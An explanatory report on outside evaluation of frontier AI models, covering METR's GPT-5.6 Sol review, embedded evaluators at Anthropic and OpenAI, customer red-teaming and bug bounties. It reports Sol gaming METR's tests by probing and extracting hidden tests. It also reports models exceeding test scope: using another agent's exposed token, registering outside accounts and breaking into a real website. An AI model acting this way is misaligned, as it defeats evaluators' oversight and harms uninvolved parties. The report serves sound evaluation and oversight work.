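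| Access | What an evaluator can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether the released product's safeguards withstand attack | What the model can do without them, and anything before release |
| Version with safeguards removed | The model's dangerous abilities | Whether the model is holding back |
| Written reasoning | Whether a poor result reflects inability, refusal or suspicion of a test | Whatever the model doesn't write down |
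| Partial view of internals, with further training | How likely a rare reply is, and whether training brings out hidden abilities | Much of how the model produces its answers |
| Weights and full internals | Behaviour that prompts don't trigger, and internal signs of deception | How the company trains, uses and monitors the model |
| Internal records and staff | Training data, past incidents, and whether the company keeps its own rules | Whatever the company doesn't record or show |

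A partial view of the internals can reveal behaviour too rare to turn up in ordinary testing. A language model writes a reply one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its k tokens:

P(reply) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

Suppose a model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of giving one particular harmful reply to a request. An evaluator who sends the request 1,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing that reply. If the evaluator can read the token probabilities, they can calculate the reply's probability without waiting for it to appear. That probability covers only one wording of the reply, so the chance of getting the same help in some form is higher.

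Because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, Apollo Research argues that evaluators need white-box access.

A company's records can change how an evaluator interprets a test result. A model that doesn't answer a dangerous question may lack the knowledge, or it may be following an instruction from the company that the evaluator hasn't seen. A company can offer an assurance instead of its records. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance discloses less than the results would, but the evaluator has to trust the company.

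### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on the developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. A developer can meet this standard through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but the Code doesn't explain which kinds of access count as which. Charnock and colleagues suggest a reading:

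| Standard in the Code | Access | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Black-box, with minimal information | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| State of the art | Grey-box, with substantial information | A significant jump in capability |
| More innovative | White-box, with comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the test |

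A developer could defend a narrower reading, since this one comes from the researchers and not from the Code.

The Code is more definite about time, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, and often find only the obvious weaknesses. A longer period can delay the release, and the developer may keep changing the model during it, so that the evaluators test a version customers never get.

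### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for which it had good black-box access. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide for outside assessors on setting up its Codex harness, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. But METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in its usual harness. In one task, Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

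| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

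METR also thinks a harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A vendor's harness guide can help evaluators draw out a model's full ability, as OpenAI argued in its May 2026 playbook. But a vendor could recommend prompts that discourage cheating during tests while it remains common elsewhere, so evaluators should try other prompts too.

Although its own measurement proved unreliable, METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so part of the evidence came from the company being tested.

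METR had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI, whose communications and legal team had to approve METR's report. They had informally agreed that OpenAI would check for confidential material and not alter the conclusions, and METR made no changes that it considered problematic. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It still called the evaluation an excellent step forward and saw value in trying out methods before adding the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

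In examples of contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything an evaluator creates or discovers by using them. Under these terms, an evaluator who found a dangerous ability in a model that OpenAI kept for internal use would need written permission to tell the public. The agreement's own terms are also confidential, so the evaluator might find it hard to explain its silence.

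OpenAI seems to have used its review lightly in METR's case. Lucas Sato, answering a question about METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, listed what METR had redacted: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of the redactions affected the report's conclusions or tone.

An evaluator may also hold back without the company asking it to. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it had set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful evaluator might drop such claims anyway. Avoiding comparisons is harder to justify, because a company has less reason to improve if the public can't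 see that a competitor does better.

### The promises of September 2026

METR wrote in its Sol report that testing a model before release can't establish whether training is teaching models to evade the company's monitoring. Finding out would require deep access to internal systems. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, could get such access.

*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 12 September 2026 that outside evaluators would have permanent access to the company's safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his promise of "employee-like access" to internal systems.

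The companies' formal commitment is weaker. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge without letting an evaluator into its offices.

Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Embedded evaluators could watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. Anthropic conceded that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI,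 so it has more reason than a nonprofit to avoid findings that would deter customers.

### METR at Anthropic

METR had already been at Anthropic for a month when Amodei made his promise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

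In October, Anthropic formally announced employee-like access for METR. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) says they could use roughly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team. It also reports that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. METR can afford to refuse them, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

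METR's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark index, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

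Inside access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

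METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

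These notices show readers where the gaps are, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained about redactions in the evidence for one of the most important findings, that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

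The public doesn't necessarily learn less when a vendor can veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. Under the new terms it has no veto, according to IT之家, yet it removed most of the key evidence. The older review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the embedded team saw much more that competitors would like to know.

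There is little sign that METR softened its conclusions to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) had publicly judged that an earlier Anthropic report on the same risk did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. The November finding that Anthropic was moving faster was also awkward for the company. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Amodei had called for slower progress while the assessment was under way. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, although some investors may have welcomed the finding.

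Anthropic defends the arrangement by comparing its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. But a bank examiner works for the state and doesn't need the bank's invitation. Critics cited by IT之家 pointed to conflicts of interest in the auditing industry and called for stronger government regulation.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, raises a different objection, one that would apply even to a perfectly independent evaluator. Cotra argues that the study of how humans might lose control of AI is too young for outsiders to rely on an evaluator's private judgment. Companies don't yet make standard claims that an auditor can confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk. A cryptography laboratory can keep a vendor's source code secret and still report a meaningful pass, because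 the standard is public. METR had no such standard for deciding how close Anthropic was to a dangerous rate of progress, so its readers need to see more of the evidence.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their own terms, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the other two assessments:

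| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, test results and monitoring records; six staff for four months |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform |
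| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, training and test runs, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety-case documents; six weeks from early December |

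METR has also agreed in outline to test OpenAI's monitoring again. In an earlier exercise, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. They could not have tested that system through the public product.

OpenAI's protocols for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce, which is taking no payment for the pilot, must also get OpenAI's approval for each person who works on site. OpenAI can screen these people on conflict-of-interest, security and confidentiality grounds. The screening could keep out someone with ties to a competitor, but it gives OpenAI no reason to reject someone who is too friendly to OpenAI.

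Goodfire has agreed to the least independent role of the four. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but if the company being tested might buy the assessor, the assessor has a financial interest that no rule about fees would cover.

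Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions. OpenAI cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and regards them as essential to the pilot. These rights are a clear improvement on the 2025 contract terms, which made the agreement itself confidential.

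Apollo has less freedom to use what employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only after establishing it independently or getting OpenAI's formal attestation. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects readers from office rumours, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of embarrassing facts.

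OpenAI decides in advance which employees may talk to Apollo, so the engineer might never mention the monitor. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. An employee with a concern about a manager is unlikely to raise it under these rules.

Transluce controls the text of its report but can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This seriously limits an embedded assessment, since a main reason for working inside a company is to examine models the public can't reach. The full findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee to which Transluce can also take disputes. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

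NPR found many safety researchers who thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, which is strong evidence that OpenAI has not kept its September promise.

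OpenAI's Lama Ahmad defended the programme, saying it gives assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that the company's researchers use. OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says the programme fulfils its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible and is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody forced it to, but he sees the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, after the pilot, which will be a better test of whether the restrictions were temporary.

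On paper, Anthropic has come closer to the September promises because METR's access is about as broad as an internal team's. But readers of METR's first report saw little of the evidence. The OpenAI assessors have not published yet, so nobody can compare how heavily the two companies redact.

### The case for limits on outsiders

Some secrecy is reasonable. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with grey-box access could use token probabilities to infer details of a model's size and design. An evaluator who knows how to get past the safety filters, or has a version of the model that refuses nothing, could use either to do real harm or let someone else steal it. An evaluator that works for several developers may also unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so Anthropic's concern about helping its competitors is plausible.

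Evaluators' own security also matters, because the more secrets they hold, the more attractive they are to attackers. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers tried to reach internal data through part of METR's systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

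Testing can also endanger people who aren't involved in it. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models went beyond the intended boundaries during tests by two outside partners.

UK AISI tested AI models in a hacking exercise on simulated networks. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the filters that block hacking. The instructions named the networks the models were allowed to attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. UK AISI identified 19 events outside the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved another developer's models. In one, Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside companies. In the other, Sol tried and failed to make a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet.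 UK AISI noticed the activity on the fourth day and contained it within about an hour.

The other partner, the security firm Irregular, had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave it to them. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. The model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, then found and used login details to operate it.

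Both incidents arose from the evaluators' set-up, and they justify strict rules on isolation and supervision when anyone tests a model with its safeguards lowered. They don't show that outsiders are more careless than developers, since OpenAI's own models had attacked Hugging Face a month earlier. OpenAI then planned to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. Refusing such requests would make testing safer, but it would also hide the abilities the tests are meant to find. Any conditions on outside tests should also apply to a developer's own tests, so that the developer can't cite safety to keep evaluators from seeing what its staff can see.

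Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the risks of wider access. Evaluators can examine a model's internals through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the company's servers, or work on site using temporary accounts, with everything they open logged. These measures take staff time, but they protect secrets without giving the company control over the evaluator's conclusions.

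An outsider who has read the full text should check a report's redactions, because a company can remove embarrassing evidence along with its trade secrets. In March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and assessed both the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them. Someone should do the same for METR's reports. Transluce's full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but a regulator or a second evaluator would have less reason than the committee to protect OpenAI. Either could read the evidence under the same confidentiality rules and tell the public whether the unpublished parts support the published conclusion.

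## Customers who run their own tests

An organisation that buys an AI system can test it without waiting for an outside evaluator. It can set the product up with its own instructions, documents and tools, and attack it with prompts the vendor has never seen. It also has a reason to be strict, because it will have to deal with any failures.

### The Ware report and the Orange Book

In 1970, a US Defense Department task force chaired by Willis Ware recommended how to protect classified information on shared computers. Murdoch and colleagues quote its view that technical experts acting for the "Responsible Authority" (the head of the department or agency that ran the computer) should inspect and test each system for as long as that authority thought necessary. For sensitive systems, the task force also wanted some unannounced break-in attempts.

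The Ware report distinguished design certification, which establishes that a product's safeguards work, from installation certification, which checks that they still work in the customer's setup and that the customer's procedures support them. The task force also wanted some of the tests repeated from time to time.

The scheme that grew out of the report covered only design. In 1983, a centre within the NSA published criteria known as the Orange Book, which placed products that passed in classes from C1 up to A1. Government staff, with help from federally funded research centres, then evaluated commercial products for the agencies that would use them.

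This brought some improvements. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, lists 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including some of successive versions of the same product. Most major vendors had their operating systems evaluated at class C2, which required the systems to control access to files and keep an audit log. These features are now common, but Lipner isn't sure the scheme was needed to get vendors to add them.

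Anderson and Fuloria report in *Certification and Evaluation* that a vendor needed a government sponsor to enter the review process, which then often took two to three years. Certified products always lagged well behind the best commercial ones. Vendors also argued with evaluators over what the criteria meant. Evaluators wanted detailed design documents even for the lower evaluation classes, and vendors hired people to write documents that their own developers didn't use.

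Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were in the strictest classes, B2 and above, where the NSA had expected the most important work. Smith (2013) reports in *TCSEC* that his team spent 211,000 hours on the secure core of a system called LOCK, or about 105 years of work for one person. The team shipped a product but never completed its A1 evaluation. Digital Equipment cancelled its own high-security system in 1990 because too few customers wanted it.

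Lipner, who had reviewed drafts of the Orange Book and later worked on security at Microsoft, concludes that the scheme did more harm than good. The government was too small a part of the market to change how vendors built their products. A customer testing an AI system has the same problem if the vendor can afford to lose that customer. The customer also can't spend two or three years on a review when vendors replace their models within months.

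### What the buyer knows and what it stands to lose

A customer can test the whole system it uses, while a certificate may cover only part of it. The IBM 4758 was a tamper-resistant device that the payments industry used to protect encryption keys. Its hardware had the highest FIPS 140 rating, but the evaluation did not cover the IBM software that controlled how people could use the keys.

That software let users move a strong, 112-bit key out of the device only in encrypted form, under another 112-bit key. Murdoch and colleagues explain how an attacker could get around this rule:

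1. The attacker had the device generate two weaker, 56-bit keys and found both by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001.
2. The attacker joined them as the two halves of a 112-bit key, which the software failed to prevent.
3. The device then accepted this key for encrypting other keys, and the attacker, who knew both halves, could decrypt them all.

Anderson and Fuloria write that most of IBM's customers hadn't realised the certificate applied only to the hardware. A bank that tested the complete device could have found the flaw, but only with the help of a skilled cryptographer.

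Buyers don't always bear the loss, either. Anderson and Fuloria describe how British banks cited the security of chip-and-PIN cards to make customers pay for disputed transactions. Card fraud rose by half in the following three years, which Anderson and Fuloria attribute partly to the banks having less incentive to prevent it. A company that uses a chatbot to screen job applicants may likewise care less about errors that harm the applicants.

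### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan Medicine

Hospitals have tested a vendor's predictive model on real patients. In 2018, the software company Epic released a model that estimates every 15 minutes each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, then checked the model against its own records.

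*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays. The researchers used AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5, to measure how well the model distinguished patients with sepsis from the rest. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Michigan measured 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts on 18% of all patients, and about one in eight of those alerted had sepsis.

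IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to two choices Epic made. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. The model could therefore get credit for recognising patients doctors had already begun to treat. Michigan used a clinical definition closer to the government's and excluded scores that came after doctors had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had studied a question less useful to hospitals.

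Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies of the original model and reports an average AUROC of 0.65. But results varied widely between hospitals, so a test at one hospital is a poor guide to how the model will perform at another.

These figures describe the first version of the model. In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, including Michigan, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. But more than 100 organisations were still using the old version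 in August 2025.

The new version still needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study doesn't show how it would perform at a hospital that skipped this step.

The hospitals' evidence also arrived late. Michigan published three years after Epic released the first version, and the four health systems published about four years after the second. A customer can get evidence sooner by running a model for a trial period without letting staff act on its output.

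### Skill, access and contracts

Many customers don't run their own tests. Healthcare Dive reports that among US hospitals using predictive models, 61% had tested accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to test. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* shows that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in 2024.

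Red teaming a language model is harder in one respect than testing a sepsis model, because a hospital can eventually find out from its records who had sepsis, but a company has no record of which chatbot replies were dangerous. Customers also can't see the model's internals or training data, and may not know when the vendor has changed the model.

A contract can give the buyer more access. The US General Services Administration buys technology for federal agencies. The first draft of its procurement clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would require vendors to make a reasonable effort to let agencies try a major new model for 30 days before it replaces the old one. Vendors would also have seven days to report any change they identified that substantially weakened the model's safeguards.

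Contracts can also prevent testing, because a red-team test has to try to bypass a product's safeguards and AI vendors' terms commonly forbid customers to do so without permission. Some software licences instead restrict publication. Database companies, for example, have used "DeWitt clauses" to stop customers from publishing performance results without the company's consent. The clauses are named after a computer scientist whose published tests embarrassed Oracle in the 1980s. Under such a clause, a hospital that found a product to be dangerous could be unable to warn other hospitals.

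GSA's draft clause would override any conflicting vendor terms. Agencies could run automated tests at any time, on the product as their staff use it, and keep the test items secret. The vendor would have to supply the necessary interfaces and could not train on the test items. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June revision kept the right to unannounced tests. The government would have to reveal its methods only if it took action against a vendor over biased AI.

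However, an unfair test is harder to challenge when its items are secret. A reasonable compromise is for the government to disclose the items when it penalises a vendor, as long as it then replaces them.

GSA published the revised clause as a draft for comment. In August, PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed some of the changes but objected that contractors could not realistically pass their obligations on to developers of open-weight models. Such a developer may have no contract with the company that sells the finished product to the government.

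GSA can also ask for things that make a product less safe for other people. Its first draft barred AI systems from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. A buyer that wants fewer refusals may design its tests to reward systems that refuse less, so its tests can't replace those of a body that represents the public.

### How many private attacks a customer needs

Suppose a customer would accept a product that fails against 2% of attacks but not one that fails against 5%. It wants at most a 5% chance of accepting the bad product and at most a 5% chance of rejecting the good one. The approximate number of attacks it needs is

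n = [1.645 × (√(0.02 × 0.98) + √(0.05 × 0.95)) / (0.05 − 0.02)]²

or about 385. The figure 1.645 comes from the normal curve and corresponds to a 5% chance of error in one direction. The two square roots measure how much chance affects the results at each failure rate. With 385 attacks, the customer should expect about 8 successes against the good product and 19 against the bad one, and can accept any product with 12 or fewer.

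Smaller tests lead to more mistakes:

| Attacks | Accept if this many or fewer succeed | Chance of accepting a 5% product | Chance of rejecting a 2% product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 26% | 14% |
| 200 | 6 | 12% | 11% |
| 385 | 12 | 5% | 5% |

To show that one product is better than another, the customer has to estimate the rates for both. If the true rates are 2% and 5%, the customer would need about 800 attacks on each product for the same protection against error. Using the same attacks on both can reduce this number, because neither product then gets an easier set by chance.

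These figures assume that each attack is a separate idea. If the customer writes m versions of each idea and their results have a correlation of ρ, it must multiply the number of attempts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five versions of each idea and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 3, so the customer needs 1,155 attempts but only 231 ideas. This may take less work, since software can produce new wordings more easily than people can think of new attacks.

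### Sharing the work among buyers

Writing the attacks is likely to cost much more than running them. If a good attack costs $100 to write and check and $2 to run and score, a customer would pay $39,270 for a test with 385 attacks. Twenty customers working separately would spend about $785,000 and repeat much of each other's work.

They could instead write 20 attacks each and share them, which would give everyone a set of 400. If m buyers share n attacks that cost w each to write and r each to run, the cost per buyer is

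n × (w / m + r)

or $2,800 in this example. Each buyer would still run all 400 on its own installation, so the results would reflect its own settings.

Sharing attacks among buyers makes leaks more likely. If each of the 20 buyers has a 2% chance of letting the attacks reach the vendor, there is a 33% chance that at least one will. A coordinator could reduce this risk by keeping the attacks and running them on each buyer's behalf. Every buyer would also need the vendor to promise not to keep the prompts or train on them.

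The second sepsis study pooled tests in another way. Wong and colleagues used the same definition of sepsis and the same analysis at all four health systems, but each system analysed its own patients and shared only the results. Banks could similarly agree on what counts as a failure while keeping their customers' data and most of their attacks private. Small buyers could join such a group even if they couldn't design a test alone, though competitors may be reluctant to tell each other about their weaknesses.

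### The vendor's kit and the customer's own attacks

A customer should first run a vendor's kit as supplied, so that it can compare its result with the vendor's. Suppose the vendor reports that 1% of the kit's 1,000 attacks succeed, but the customer finds that 3% do. The difference is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The customer may have a different version of the model, or the customer's instructions to the model may have weakened the safeguards. If the customer had altered the kit first, such a problem would be harder to trace.

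If the customer runs the vendor's kit and gets the same 1% failure rate, it has confirmed only that its installation behaves like the vendor's. It needs its own attacks to find out whether the vendor tuned the product to the kit. Even 50 would have a 92% chance of producing at least one success if the product failed against 5% of such attacks, and a 64% chance if it failed against 2%. A set this small can therefore reveal weaknesses, but it can't show whether the failure rate is 5% or 2%.

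A customer should base its attacks on its own work. A bank, for example, could hide instructions in a loan application and see whether its AI agent reveals another client's details. Rewording the prompts in the vendor's kit would be easier, but it would be a much weaker check.

Inspect, UK AISI's free, open-source testing framework, lets a customer run its own tests without building a harness. A test in Inspect has a dataset of items, a solver that controls how the model works through them, and a scorer. The customer can replace the dataset and keep the rest, run the same test on models from different vendors, and read a log of each attempt. The customer should keep the new dataset private.

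Customers should also check the scoring rule, as Michigan did. If the hospital had run Epic's model on its own patients but kept Epic's definition of sepsis, it would probably have reported higher accuracy. A bank might count any disclosure of a client's name as a failure, while the vendor's scorer flags only passwords and account numbers.

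## Bug bounties and other payments for finding failures

A bank that writes its own attacks can only test for what its staff think of. With a bug bounty, an organisation can draw on the ideas of hundreds of outsiders and pay only for the failures they find.

A certification laboratory tests a product against set requirements, but in a bug bounty anyone the vendor admits can attack it in any way the rules allow. The vendor pays only for valid reports of failures, so participants have no reason to be lenient.

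### From the rules to public disclosure

Most bounties follow the same steps:

1. The vendor publishes rules on which products and failures count, what participants may do and how much it will pay.
2. Participants look for failures, usually in their own time. Some bounties are open to everyone, while others admit only vetted applicants.
3. A participant who finds something sends a report explaining how to reproduce it. If several people report the same flaw, usually only the first gets paid.
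4. The vendor, or a bounty platform such as HackerOne, checks whether the finding is real, new and within scope, and how serious it is. This is called triage.
5. The vendor pays the participant, usually more for a more serious flaw.
6. The vendor repairs the product and sends the repair to users.
7. The vendor or the participant publishes the details.

The order of the last two steps matters because attackers can use a published flaw against anyone who hasn't updated. *Stronger with every update* (2026), by Google's Chrome security team, explains that attackers can also work out a flaw from its fix, which appears in Chrome's public code before most users receive it. Google discloses every security flaw that reaches the main version of Chrome, whether its own staff or an outsider found it.

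A vendor can't easily train a model to pass an open search for failures, because it doesn't know what people will try, but it may know exactly what their goal is. If the prize is for getting a model to answer ten particular questions, the vendor can train the model to refuse those ten. An evaluator could check for this by running the participants' best attacks on similar questions the vendor has never seen.

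A developer can also teach to the test when repairing a failure, by training the model to refuse only the reported prompt. A good bounty would pay again for a variant of that prompt that works after the repair.

The vendor still sets the scope and the prices, judges the findings and often decides what participants can publish. In March 2026, Mozilla narrowed what earns the top reward for flaws in its Firefox browser. According to Attack & Defense's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), participants can now get it only for escaping the browser's sandbox, the isolated area where it handles web pages, and taking over the unsandboxed parent process. Mozilla was about to put the graphics software in its own sandbox on every operating system, so it had a good reason to pay less for graphics flaws. But if Mozilla pays fewer top rewards after such a change, outsiders can't conclude from this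 that the browser has become safer.

### What bounties have found in software

The early bounties for Chrome and Firefox cost very little. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of each:

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Rewards paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average cost per reward | About $1,160 | $3,000 |
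| Share of the flaws in security advisories that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |
| Payment | Usually low, with a chance of a large reward | Fixed |

SecurityWeek reported the researchers' estimate that bounties could be two to hundreds of times as cost-effective as hiring experts. The vendor's costs are low partly because participants do a lot of unpaid work. Most people who earned a reward earned only one, and the figures exclude those who found nothing. About three-quarters of the flaws came from other sources, so the bounties supplemented the vendors' own testing.

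The number of flaws found also doesn't fully measure a bounty's value. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a later study of the same two browsers, points out that a report is worth more if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw before the vendor's staff did. A vendor gains little from paying for a report of a flaw that its own team would have fixed the next day.

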